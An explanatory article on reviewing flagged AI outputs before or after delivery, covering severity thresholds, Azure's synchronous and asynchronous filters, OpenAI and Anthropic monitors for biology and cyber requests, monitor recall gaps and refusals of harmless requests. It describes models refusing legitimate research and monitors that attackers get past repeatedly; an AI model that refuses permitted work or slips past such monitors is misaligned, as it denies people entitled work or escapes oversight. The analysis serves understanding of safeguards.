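# Human review of flagged AI outputs, before or after delivery: delays and severity thresholds

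## How flagged outputs reach a human reviewer

Companies that offer chatbots and other AI systems use software to check their outputs. When the software flags an output as possibly harmful, a person may review it. Review before delivery delays the output, while review afterwards avoids the delay but means any harm can begin before the reviewer sees it.

Software can also withhold an output without any human involvement, and readers often mistake this for human review. Companies' wording makes the mistake easy. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, for example, describes "a combination of automated technologies and human review" without specifying whether staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, read anything before users do. More detailed descriptions suggest that any staff review of ordinary chatbot answers happens after the conversation.

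### From the request to the screen

If a user asks a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the answer could keep someone safe or help someone make a poisonous gas.

Software can scan a request and block it before the chatbot writes anything. Google's *Safety settings*, written for developers who build on the company's Gemini models, explains that a blocked request fails and returns no text. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the classifiers the company uses with its chatbot, Claude. These are AI models that sort text into categories such as spam or malware. If a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can take the milder step of adding instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer entirely.

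Next, the model writes its answer. By default, OpenAI's system for developers finishes the whole answer before sending it, according to the company's *Streaming responses*. Developers can instead stream the answer, so that the user sees the beginning while the model is still writing the rest. Streaming shortens the wait, but any check that runs during it has to work with unfinished text, which OpenAI warns is harder to evaluate. For example, an answer that begins by naming two cleaning products could go on to warn against mixing them or give instructions for making a dangerous mixture.

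Li, Sheng and colleagues explain in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) that a check on the complete answer either comes too late, because the user has already read the text, or makes the user wait until the end. Their software runs alongside the model, scores each new token (a word or a piece of one) and stops the answer once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens. In their tests, it came close to the accuracy of a complete check after the first 18% of the tokens, on average. With streaming, the user has already seen that part. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes software that estimates how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer would be. Its developers trained it on many sampled continuations of the same beginnings, and one small version had a miss rate of 3.5%.

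Once an answer is complete, software can check it again, sometimes with a slower, more careful model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that select content for a larger reasoning model, which in some cases runs in the background so that users don't have to wait. People can also flag outputs. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* invites reports about conversations that users have shared.

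Human review usually begins at this stage. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They then dismiss the case, pass it on for closer examination or conclude that the user has broken the rules. This kind of review depends on having a history to read, and there is very little of it when a first answer is still waiting for release.

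### Flags, thresholds and false alarms

Software or a user can flag an output, a conversation or an account as possibly harmful. A typical flag comes from the moderation software that OpenAI offers to developers, which returns a yes or no, along with a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm. Each score is the software's confidence that the text belongs in that category.

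Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score that triggers a given action. With hypothetical numbers, a developer might record every output that scores above 0.3, send those above 0.6 to a person and block those above 0.9. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

Software can flag a refusal because it discusses harmful content, or a sensible warning about cleaning products. A harmless output that gets flagged is a false positive. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are in fact harmful, can be low even when the software is good, because harmful outputs are rare. If 1,000 of a million answers are harmful, and the software catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it flags 950 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is just under 9%, so reviewers who work through the flags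 spend most of their time on harmless answers.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons for having a person look at a flag: to confirm real misuse and to clear false positives. Published figures on bans give only a weak indication of how often reviewers clear false positives. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over one in ten of those appealed. That rate doesn't measure precision, because the figures cover bans of every kind, including those for breaking the rules on where people may use Claude, and the number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans.

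### Four arrangements

Once a flag exists, companies can arrange the decision in four ways, which differ in who decides and in what has to wait.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What waits |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check with a hold | Software | The answer |
| Synchronous review | A person | The answer, message or action |
| Asynchronous review | A person | Nothing |
| Mixed form | A person | A consequence: an alert, a ban, a police report |

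A hold is the time during which a check or review keeps an output back. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a hold by software alone. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets developers filter a streamed answer in two modes. In the default "synchronous" mode, the filter collects a piece of the answer, scans it and only then releases it, which adds some delay. In the "asynchronous" mode, each piece goes out at once while the filter works in the background. If the filter finds something inappropriate, it blocks the rest, but the user may already have seen the offending part. The table uses the same two terms for human review, but no person takes part in either AWS mode.

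In the standard example of synchronous review, a patient writes to a clinic through an online portal, a language model drafts a reply, and a clinician corrects it before sending. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, nearly all drafts needed edits before they were sent. The process probably works as well as it does because patients who write to a clinic expect to wait anyway. Website operators use an older term, pre-moderation, for checking content before publication, but a person doesn't always do the checking. TechTarget applies the term to word filters that reject posts automatically.

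One example of asynchronous review is a service that Anthropic has designed for business customers. Software analyses a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details, and sends flags to the customer's own staff after the answers have been delivered. Many of these customers, including banks, work under rules about who may see their information, so they wanted their own staff to do the review.

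ChatGPT's parental alerts are an example of the mixed form. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, and in rare cases OpenAI may notify the parent if both software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The reviewer decides whether to notify the parent, but that decision doesn't affect the chatbot's answer.

### Preventing harm and limiting it

Only review before delivery can prevent the harm that a particular output would do. If a clinician deletes a wrong dose from a draft, the patient never reads it. But this works only if the clinician notices the mistake. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a simulated exercise in which all but one of the physicians "sent" at least one reply that contained an error. The exercise shows that a doctor's approval doesn't guarantee that a reply is correct, but because the patients were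 fictitious, it can't establish how often such errors happen in a clinic.

University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, an essay about AI in university services, argues that staff who must approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations soon approve them routinely, particularly when approval takes one click and disagreement takes several steps. A useful reviewer can see the original material, has time to read it and can reject the recommendation. The essay rests on reasoning rather than measurements. If it is right, a company that holds every output for human review gains too little safety to justify the delay, and the extra cases may make reviewers worse at judging the serious ones.

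Review after delivery can limit further harm but can't undo harm already done. A company can retract the answer, though this helps little if the user has copied it. It can warn the user, or restrict or ban the account, to stop the next request. It can alert others, such as a parent or the police. It can also correct the system to protect later users. Anthropic, for example, describes using flagged problems to adjust the rewards in a model's training or the standing instructions of a model already in use.

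How much harm these measures can prevent depends largely on how quickly the harm follows the output. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack may need days or weeks before acting, so a review completed the next day can still help prevent the attack. The same review would be too late for someone who takes the wrong dose the night they get the output.

Later review has the advantage of giving the reviewer more to look at. OpenAI points out that a single message may seem harmless when the pattern across a long conversation is not. Anthropic similarly notes that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately is not enough. Holding each answer until a person approved it would have the same problem, so it would add long delays and still miss much of this kind of harm.

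The hold in the mixed form protects the user from a different harm, the consequences of a false positive, such as a call to the police about a short story. When the flag is correct, the hold delays help.

### Severity and probability

A severity level is a grade for how bad a harm would be if it happened. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded wrong treatment steps on a World Health Organization scale with five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Mild" means symptoms with minimal or short-term loss of function that need little or no treatment. "Death" means the incident probably caused or hastened death.

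*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades chatbot content on a similar scale: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. It then sets three thresholds for what counts as safe. A strict platform allows only benign content, a moderate one also allows low severity, and a loose one allows everything up to and including moderate severity. *BingoGuard* (2025) argues that filters without such grades tend to block too much or let harmful material through. But severity is hard to grade. In *FlexGuard*, when a language model proposed labels for chatbot answers and people checked them, the two agreed on only 63%.

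The probability of harm is separate from its severity. For example, one answer might contain a crude insult that has a 90% chance of briefly offending the reader, while another advises a patient about a heart medicine and has a 2% chance of containing an error that could kill. A filter that blocks any answer more than 50% likely to do harm would stop the insult and release the medical advice. About 20 in every 1,000 such medical answers would contain the dangerous error.

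Google tells developers that the adjustable filters in its Gemini service act only on the probability that content is unsafe, not on its severity. It gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though many people would consider the second more severe. Probability here usually means the chance that a text or picture belongs in a category, not the chance that anybody gets hurt. In an example from OpenAI, a single frame of a war film correctly scores above 0.8 for violence, even though nobody is in danger.

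A company therefore can't turn a confidence score into a severity grade by raising the threshold, because the cases with the highest confidence scores aren't necessarily the most severe. Results from Ding and colleagues fit this explanation. They tuned a separate threshold for each of the three platforms on existing moderation models that classify content as safe or unsafe. One model, Qwen3Guard, still did 19.2% worse on user requests under the loose standard than under the strict one, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

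Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that scores both the probability and the severity of harm. In the default method for developers, it blocks an answer if either score reaches the chosen level. This catches answers that are unlikely to cause harm but could cause serious harm, but it also stops many harmless ones, 98 out of every 100 in the heart medicine example. Those 98 users get no answer if software makes the decision, and a delayed answer if a person does. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how long it is and how bad the other two cases would have been.

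## Microsoft Azure: filtering before or during display, with staff review afterwards

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, lets other companies build products on AI models, including OpenAI's. If a bank uses Azure to run a chatbot, for example, the bank is the customer and the person typing questions is the user.

Microsoft checks the text in two separate ways. An automated content filter grades each request and answer and can block either. Abuse monitoring then checks for signs that someone is misusing a customer's service, and this is the only stage at which Microsoft's staff may read the text. By then the filter has already released or blocked the answer, so staff review does not delay it.

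### What the filter blocks

The filter uses classifiers that grade text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Under Microsoft's definitions for violence, "low" includes violent scenes in fiction, "medium" includes instructions for hurting a person or an animal, and "high" includes plans for a bombing.

By default, the filter blocks medium- and high-severity content in both requests and answers. Customers can set a different threshold for each category and treat requests and answers differently.

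| Threshold | What the filter blocks | Who may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high | Any customer |
| Medium (default) | Medium and high | Any customer |
| High | High only | Any customer |
| Off, or labels without blocking | Nothing | Customers with Microsoft's approval |

A low threshold therefore gives the strictest filter. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes it that way, but Microsoft elsewhere labels the same setting "least restrictive". Microsoft also advises customers to start with a restrictive filter by choosing "higher severity thresholds". Taken literally, this advice would produce a loose filter, which could let through the medium-severity text that the default blocks.

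A stricter filter can also be less safe. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm text is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default setting lets that request through to the model. If the customer set a low threshold for requests, the filter would block it, and the person would get an error or a message the customer had prepared.

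The grades also cover only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so the filter would probably grade an answer giving the wrong dose of a heart medicine as safe. Microsoft offers a check that compares an answer with documents the customer supplies. This might catch the error, but it is off by default.

### The default mode: check, then show

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes what happens when a customer streams answers in the default mode:

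1. The model starts writing, and Azure collects the text in a buffer, a temporary store that the user can't see.
2. The classifiers grade the text in the buffer.
3. If the text is below the customer's threshold, Azure releases it. Otherwise, Azure blocks it and sends the customer's application an error.
4. Azure repeats these steps with the next piece until the answer ends or the filter blocks something.

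The user therefore sees the answer arrive in blocks instead of word by word. Software holds the text only briefly, and Microsoft estimates that the filter adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it scans text. An ordinary chatbot has two such points, the request and the answer, so the total is about 100 to 200 milliseconds. A software agent, which can use tools such as a search engine, can have two more, one when it calls the tool and one when the result comes back. With a single tool call, the total is then about 200 to 400 milliseconds.

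Users may notice the buffering more than the scanning, because they also have to wait for the model to write enough text to fill each block. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, describes streaming from Azure as slow and "in big chunks". According to the page, some developers have reported that switching to Azure's other mode fixes the problem.

The default mode can still show the start of a harmful answer, because Azure releases each block as soon as it passes the filter. If customers turn streaming off, the user normally gets nothing from a rejected answer, although Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warns that part of a longer one may occasionally get through.

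A more serious gap is that Azure sends answers unfiltered when the filter is offline or can't finish in time. The response includes an error message, which Microsoft advises customers to check for. A bank's chatbot can therefore keep running when the filter fails, but the bank's threshold has no effect until the filter is working again. A customer that wanted a strict hold would have to program its application to keep back any answer that arrived with this error.

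### The Asynchronous Filter: show, then check

In the other mode, the Asynchronous Filter, Azure shows the user each word as the model writes it, without buffering, while the classifiers run in the background. If the classifiers find a violation, Azure stops the answer and notifies the customer's application.

Microsoft guarantees that this signal will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 170 words of English, so a short answer could appear in full before the signal arrives. The guarantee sets no time limit, so a slower model would leave the text on screen for longer. At 250 characters a second, a model would take four seconds to write 1,000 characters.

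The customer's application then has to deal with what the user has already seen, because Azure only sends text to the application and has no control over the user's screen. Microsoft strongly recommends that the application read the filter's results as they arrive and take steps such as removing the text or showing safety information.

To do this, the application has to match each result to the right text. Each result gives the character positions of the text it covers, but not the text itself. A separate number gives the position up to which the filter has finished checking. Several results can cover the same words, so a later result may flag a problem that an earlier one didn't.

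Microsoft illustrates this with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The application receives the opening words of an answer, then a filter result covering 991 characters, and finally a signal that the filter has stopped the answer because it contains protected text. In another sample, with a harmless answer, the last filter result arrives after the message that the model has finished. An application that stopped reading results at that message could therefore miss a violation near the end and leave the text on screen.

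Removal isn't always possible. An application can't take back an answer it has read aloud, and if it has already put the text into an email, it would have to recall the email too. Microsoft also warns that its promise to defend customers against some copyright claims over the output of its AI services might not cover protected material that the filter flags only after release.

Microsoft recommends the default mode for applications that need the most safety or can't remove text after showing it, such as a public chatbot in a regulated industry. It recommends the Asynchronous Filter when speed is critical and the application can remove text and has other safety controls. Its examples are creative writing assistants and tools for a company's own programmers.

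An earlier version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation described the Asynchronous Filter as a preview feature for customers who had approval to modify their filters. Any customer can now turn it on, so each customer in effect decides whether its users wait for the check. Turning filtering off still requires approval.

### One answer in both modes

Suppose a company runs a recruitment assistant on Azure with the default threshold, and a manager asks it for advice on filling an office job. The model writes a 2,400-character answer at 250 characters a second. Most of the answer is sensible, but between characters 800 and 900 the model argues that old people should not be hired, especially to work with computers. Microsoft uses almost the same statement as its example of medium-severity hate. Assume for this example that each buffer holds 500 characters.

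In the default mode, the manager waits about two seconds while the first buffer fills, plus a fraction of a second for the check. The first 500 characters are harmless, so Azure releases them. The next 500 contain the offending sentence. The classifiers grade them as medium severity, so Azure withholds them and ends the answer. The manager sees only some ordinary advice that breaks off, perhaps with a notice from the application explaining why.

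With the Asynchronous Filter, the manager starts reading almost immediately. The offending sentence is complete after 3.6 seconds. The signal may come straight away or as late as character 1,900, another four seconds later. The application then removes the answer, but by that time the manager may have read the sentence and much of what followed. If the developers never programmed the application to remove text, the sentence stays on the screen.

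If the customer had raised its threshold to high, the manager would have received the whole answer in either mode, because the filter would not have acted on it. The mode only determines whether the filter acts before or after the user sees the text.

Seeing an insulting opinion for four seconds probably does limited harm, but that could be long enough to copy down a method of suicide, which Microsoft grades as high severity. It would make sense to hold only the text that might be severe and stream the rest, but the settings don't allow this directly. In Microsoft's template for setting up a filter, the customer chooses one mode for the whole configuration, not one for each severity level.

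Customers can partly avoid this by choosing the configuration separately for each request. For example, an application could use the default mode whenever a user mentions self-harm and the Asynchronous Filter for everything else. It would have to choose before the model wrote anything, so a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question would still reach the screen unchecked.

Azure's two modes work much like AWS's synchronous and asynchronous modes. AWS doesn't let customers mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because masking a phone number, for instance, does little good once the user has seen it.

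### When Microsoft's staff read the text

Abuse monitoring mainly assesses a customer's pattern of use. According to Microsoft, the system scores how often harmful text appears in requests and answers, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to get round a model's safety rules would raise the score, as would a large volume of high-severity text. The system also accounts for how the pattern is changing and how urgent it seems.

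Microsoft may then select a sample of the flagged text for review, which another AI model does by default. A person may review the text if the automated review has too little confidence in its result for a complex case, or if it is unavailable. The person follows written guidelines to confirm or correct the software's judgement. A flag therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone at Microsoft will read the text, and Microsoft sets no public deadline for reading it.

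Microsoft allows only authorised employees to read the text, and they must use specially secured computers and get a manager's approval for access. They can look only at text that the system has flagged or linked to a possible pattern of abuse. For models that a customer runs in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must also be located there.

If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, but severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. In the recruitment example, an email might prompt the company to change its assistant's instructions, which would help later users but not the manager who had already read the answer.

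Abuse monitoring can also miss a single dangerous answer. It relies partly on classifiers that, like the filter, grade text for harm, so it may also fail to flag an answer that the filter rates as safe.

### How long text is kept, and opting out

For a person to review text later, Microsoft has to store it. Its privacy page used to give a limit of 30 days. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that the page no longer gave this limit. A Microsoft employee replied in February 2025 that the limit still applied. The October 2025 version of the page describes the store but gives no period, so 30 days is the best available figure, not a firm commitment. When an AI model does the review, the monitoring system doesn't store the text.

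Customers that don't want Microsoft's staff to read their text, or have no right to allow it, can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. A hospital that handles patients' records might do so. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. Turning off the content filter requires separate approval, so a hospital could opt out of human review and still block harmful answers.

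Once Microsoft approves the change, it stops storing requests and answers for abuse monitoring, and its staff no longer review them. Customers can confirm this in their Azure settings, where the content logging entry should read "false". Automated review may continue, checking text as the user sends it or the model writes it.

Turning off human review gives the customer more privacy but removes a safeguard against the software's mistakes. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without it. Suppose a hospital's assistant discusses self-harm with many patients, and the software mistakes this for abuse. With ordinary monitoring, a Microsoft employee could read some of the conversations and correct the mistake. Without human review, the hospital would have to use its own records to show that the conversations were legitimate. Microsoft could also limit or suspend the hospital's access,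 and may ask a customer in this position to turn human review back on.

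## OpenAI and Anthropic: holding answers about biology and cyberattacks

Azure's filter covers four general categories of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic add checks for biology and cybersecurity, where a harmful answer could contribute to many deaths or enormous losses. Both are "dual use", meaning the same information has good and bad uses. For example, vaccine researchers study dangerous viruses, and people who protect a bank's network need to know how someone could break in.

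Both companies rely on software to stop the most dangerous answers. Staff may look at an account later, but neither company describes staff reading an answer while the user waits.

### How OpenAI holds an answer

OpenAI tells developers that its software sorts requests by risk. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can delay the streamed answer while it runs additional checks. Streaming begins if the answer passes; otherwise, the request stops and the user sees none of the answer. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading symbol during the wait.

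OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes this check as automated. It says the answer may take longer than usual but doesn't give a typical delay. It also says that a notice about the check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

A newer kind of hold can interrupt an answer that has already started. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and introduces "activation classifiers" for the first two. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. When their pattern suggests that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the rest of the answer; otherwise, the answer resumes.

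OpenAI's design comes close to holding only the text that might be severe and streaming everything else, which Azure's settings don't allow. It also lets the activation classifiers be oversensitive, because if the second check corrects a false alarm, the user still gets the answer after a pause.

OpenAI uses the activation classifiers to pause answers only in higher-risk uses. A two-stage monitor covers all conversations with all three models:

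1. A fast classifier decides whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A school question about viruses could get this far.
2. If it does, a larger model trained to reason about safety decides which type of threat the answer belongs to, if any. It blocks answers that OpenAI's rules class as high risk.

The first stage therefore selects content by subject, and the second by how dangerous it is. OpenAI writes that the monitor sends riskier cyber content for "deeper review", but the reviewer it then describes is the larger model.

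A vaccine researcher might ask GPT-5.6 Sol why an experiment on a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI cites help with such an experiment as an example of what the monitor restricts, because it could also help someone with worse intentions. The answer might pause and then disappear, even though the request was honest and the software worked as OpenAI intended.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design for a more capable model. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous abilities. For accounts that seem riskier, OpenAI now applies a stricter version of the model's own rules, under which the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally allow. The monitor also considers more context for these users. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have the same safeguards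 as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

### How much the monitor catches

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 monitor on deliberately difficult cases, some from real use and some artificial. It published the monitor's recall, the share of high-risk cases it caught.

| Subject | Recall on requests | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

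The monitor therefore missed about one in 20 of the biology cases and almost one in five of the cyber cases. Since OpenAI chose hard examples, these figures don't show how much the monitor misses in ordinary use.

Checking both the request and the answer seems to help less than one might hope. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, together they would catch 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cyber cases, assuming that "overall" counts a case as caught when the monitor flagged either the request or the answer. The actual results are lower, especially in cybersecurity, so the two checks seem to miss many of the same cases.

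This weakens one argument for accepting an imperfect monitor. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer getting through because it expects attackers to need repeated help. A serious cyberattack, for example, could take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the monitor caught 80.6% of dangerous answers and each miss was independent of the others, someone who needed just three such answers would get all of them less than 1% of the time. But someone who finds a weakness that works repeatedly has much better odds.

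The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found such weaknesses in the cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A software hold therefore makes serious misuse harder but does not reliably prevent it, so OpenAI still needs to look for patterns of misuse afterwards.

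### How much the checks cost harmless users

Recall doesn't measure false positives. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and admits they can cause friction for harmless users. It doesn't specify how much of the additional blocked activity was harmless.

The best published evidence on harmless users comes from tests of the models with and without certain safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how often the safeguarded models refused requests they should refuse and answered harmless ones. OpenAI tested the models' own refusals without the monitor. It also measured how often the models could write a small program to prove that a software flaw is exploitable, a task many security teams need done.

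| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology requests that should be refused: share refused (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests: share answered (SecureBio) | 99% | 95.3% |
| Severe biology requests: share handled safely by the model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests: share not refused by the model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Programs that prove a flaw: share completed with standard access | 5% | 2.4% |
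| Programs that prove a flaw: share completed with special access for defenders | 90% | 92% |

OpenAI made Astra safer in biology but less helpful to harmless users. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests that got no proper answer rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the monitor.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 biology requests are dangerous. At SecureBio's rates, Sol would refuse about 7 of the dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones, while Astra would refuse about 8 dangerous requests and 470 harmless ones. Astra would therefore refuse about 220 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one. The real number could be much lower, because a test like this probably contains more borderline requests than ordinary use does, or higher if dangerous requests are rarer than 1 in 1,000.

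In cybersecurity, the downside for ordinary users is much clearer. With standard access, Astra almost never completes programs that prove a flaw exists. Security teams use such programs to decide which flaws to fix first, so blocking them could leave a serious flaw open for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix vulnerabilities.

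OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's system card, warned that the company's checks might also slow, pause or stop tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including long tasks by software agents. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

### Warnings and suspended access

OpenAI also acts against accounts, which takes longer. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated deadline, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model.

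One user could therefore cause everyone else in the organisation to lose access. To prevent this, developers can label each request with a safety identifier, a code that distinguishes users without revealing their names. OpenAI can then block a single user. In biology and chemistry, it blocks the identifier completely after what it considers a high-confidence violation, and can't currently unblock it.

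OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a different procedure, in which OpenAI may temporarily limit access to the model "while activity is reviewed" if suspicious activity passes a threshold. This resembles a hold, but it delays the user's future work rather than one answer. Users who think OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore their access "before the 7-day period ends", which suggests that a restriction normally lasts a week. In the warning procedure, by contrast, OpenAI cuts off access after the seven days have passed.

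OpenAI mentions human review at two points in these procedures. According to both system cards, accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases, manual review". According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may suspend an individual user's access "after human review and warnings". This is the mixed form of review, because a person reviews the case before OpenAI suspends access, but OpenAI doesn't hold the user's answers for that review.

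On the same page, OpenAI doesn't commit to human review before it suspends a whole organisation that has no safety identifiers, or specify who reviews the activity during a temporary restriction. If a person does, a security team that the software has wrongly flagged could lose all access to the model for days while waiting for the review, which would be much more disruptive than the software holding a single answer.

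### Why later review needs stored text

Software and human reviewers can find a pattern across a month of conversations only if someone has kept them. Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests or the answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's staff can't review this content, and that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately.

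OpenAI partly compensates for zero data retention by adding checks on these customers' individual cyber requests and blocking more of them at the time. A suspicious request may return an error, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer. These customers get more privacy but may have more interruptions, because the software has to act on the information in a single request.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed another solution, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The text must still be stored, so OpenAI requires customers who use the system with zero data retention to provide storage that they control.

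This arrangement lets software review past conversations without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. But as with Azure customers that opt out of human review, a customer that the software wrongly flagged might have to use its own records to clear itself.

### Anthropic's real-time and offline layers

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, distinguishes checks that can stop an answer from checks that come later.

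The real-time layer used classifiers to scan requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, initially only about biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, uses that might be acceptable but were close to prohibited ones, and clearly harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each. Anthropic aimed to stop extended help with a weapon, not to hide every fact that is easy to find elsewhere.

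The offline layer examined interactions afterwards. Because no user was waiting, Anthropic could use slower checks that needed more computing power and gave better results, though they couldn't intervene right away. These checks could reveal what the real-time classifiers had missed and how often the classifiers had blocked something harmless. Anthropic planned to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a serious weakness.

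The report describes monitoring systems, so "offline" may mean only that software checks the text later, without a person reading it.

Since 2025, Anthropic has greatly broadened the real-time layer. In 2026 it released Claude Fable, a line of more capable models. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers now check every request to these models for offensive cyber techniques, dual-use biology and some work on building advanced AI. They also check what the model reads, such as files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

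For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

| Type of request | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
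| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow, though some mistakes will occur |

Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In terms of the earlier heart medicine example, Anthropic has lowered the probability of harm at which it acts because the possible harm is severe.

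Anthropic blocks a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, including some about drug design, and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. Yet it also names biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, probably because it intends to block many of these requests and so doesn't count them as mistakes. The false positive rate can therefore be low even when many legitimate researchers, such as scientists working on new drugs, are blocked.

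Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required business customers who use its most capable models to let the company keep requests and answers for 30 days, even if they otherwise have zero data retention. Anthropic says this is because espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in some cases, such as when software has flagged the content, and Anthropic logs each time they do.

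Many regulated businesses found this rule hard to accept, so Anthropic designed its service for business customers to let them keep the text in their own cloud accounts, as well as have their own staff review the flags. Until the service is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. OpenAI and Anthropic have reached similar compromises, in which the customer keeps the text and the AI company's software looks for patterns in it.

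### Is the hold worth it?

The argument for holding answers automatically is that the harm could be grave and there is too little time for a person to review them first. A user who expects an answer in seconds won't wait while OpenAI finds a reviewer who understands virology. Software can at least stop the clearest cases before the user gets the information.

In biology, however, reviewers are short of time because the user is waiting, not because an attack could come quickly. Both companies expect someone who wants to build a biological weapon to need repeated help over a long period. So one could argue that they should deliver the answers and investigate suspicious accounts afterwards, which would spare the vaccine researcher the wait.

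A ban doesn't take back what someone has learned, and the company can't know whether the answer was an early step or the last thing the user needed. A banned user can also open another account, which is why OpenAI asks developers to have controls against it. In cybersecurity there may be less time to intervene, since a software agent can act on an answer immediately.

These are good reasons to hold an answer for a few seconds, even if most held answers turn out to be harmless, but weaker reasons to refuse it. At the rates in the SecureBio example, refusing 220 more harmless requests might be reasonable if it stops one answer that could lead to an epidemic, but not if that answer only repeats a textbook. Whether a refusal is justified depends on how much the answer adds to what the user could get elsewhere, and neither company publishes enough information to judge this for the answers it blocks.

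### What blocked researchers can do

The quickest remedy for a blocked request is to use another model. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, retry the request on a less capable one. Claude's apps switch models automatically by default. Anthropic sends most blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and most blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

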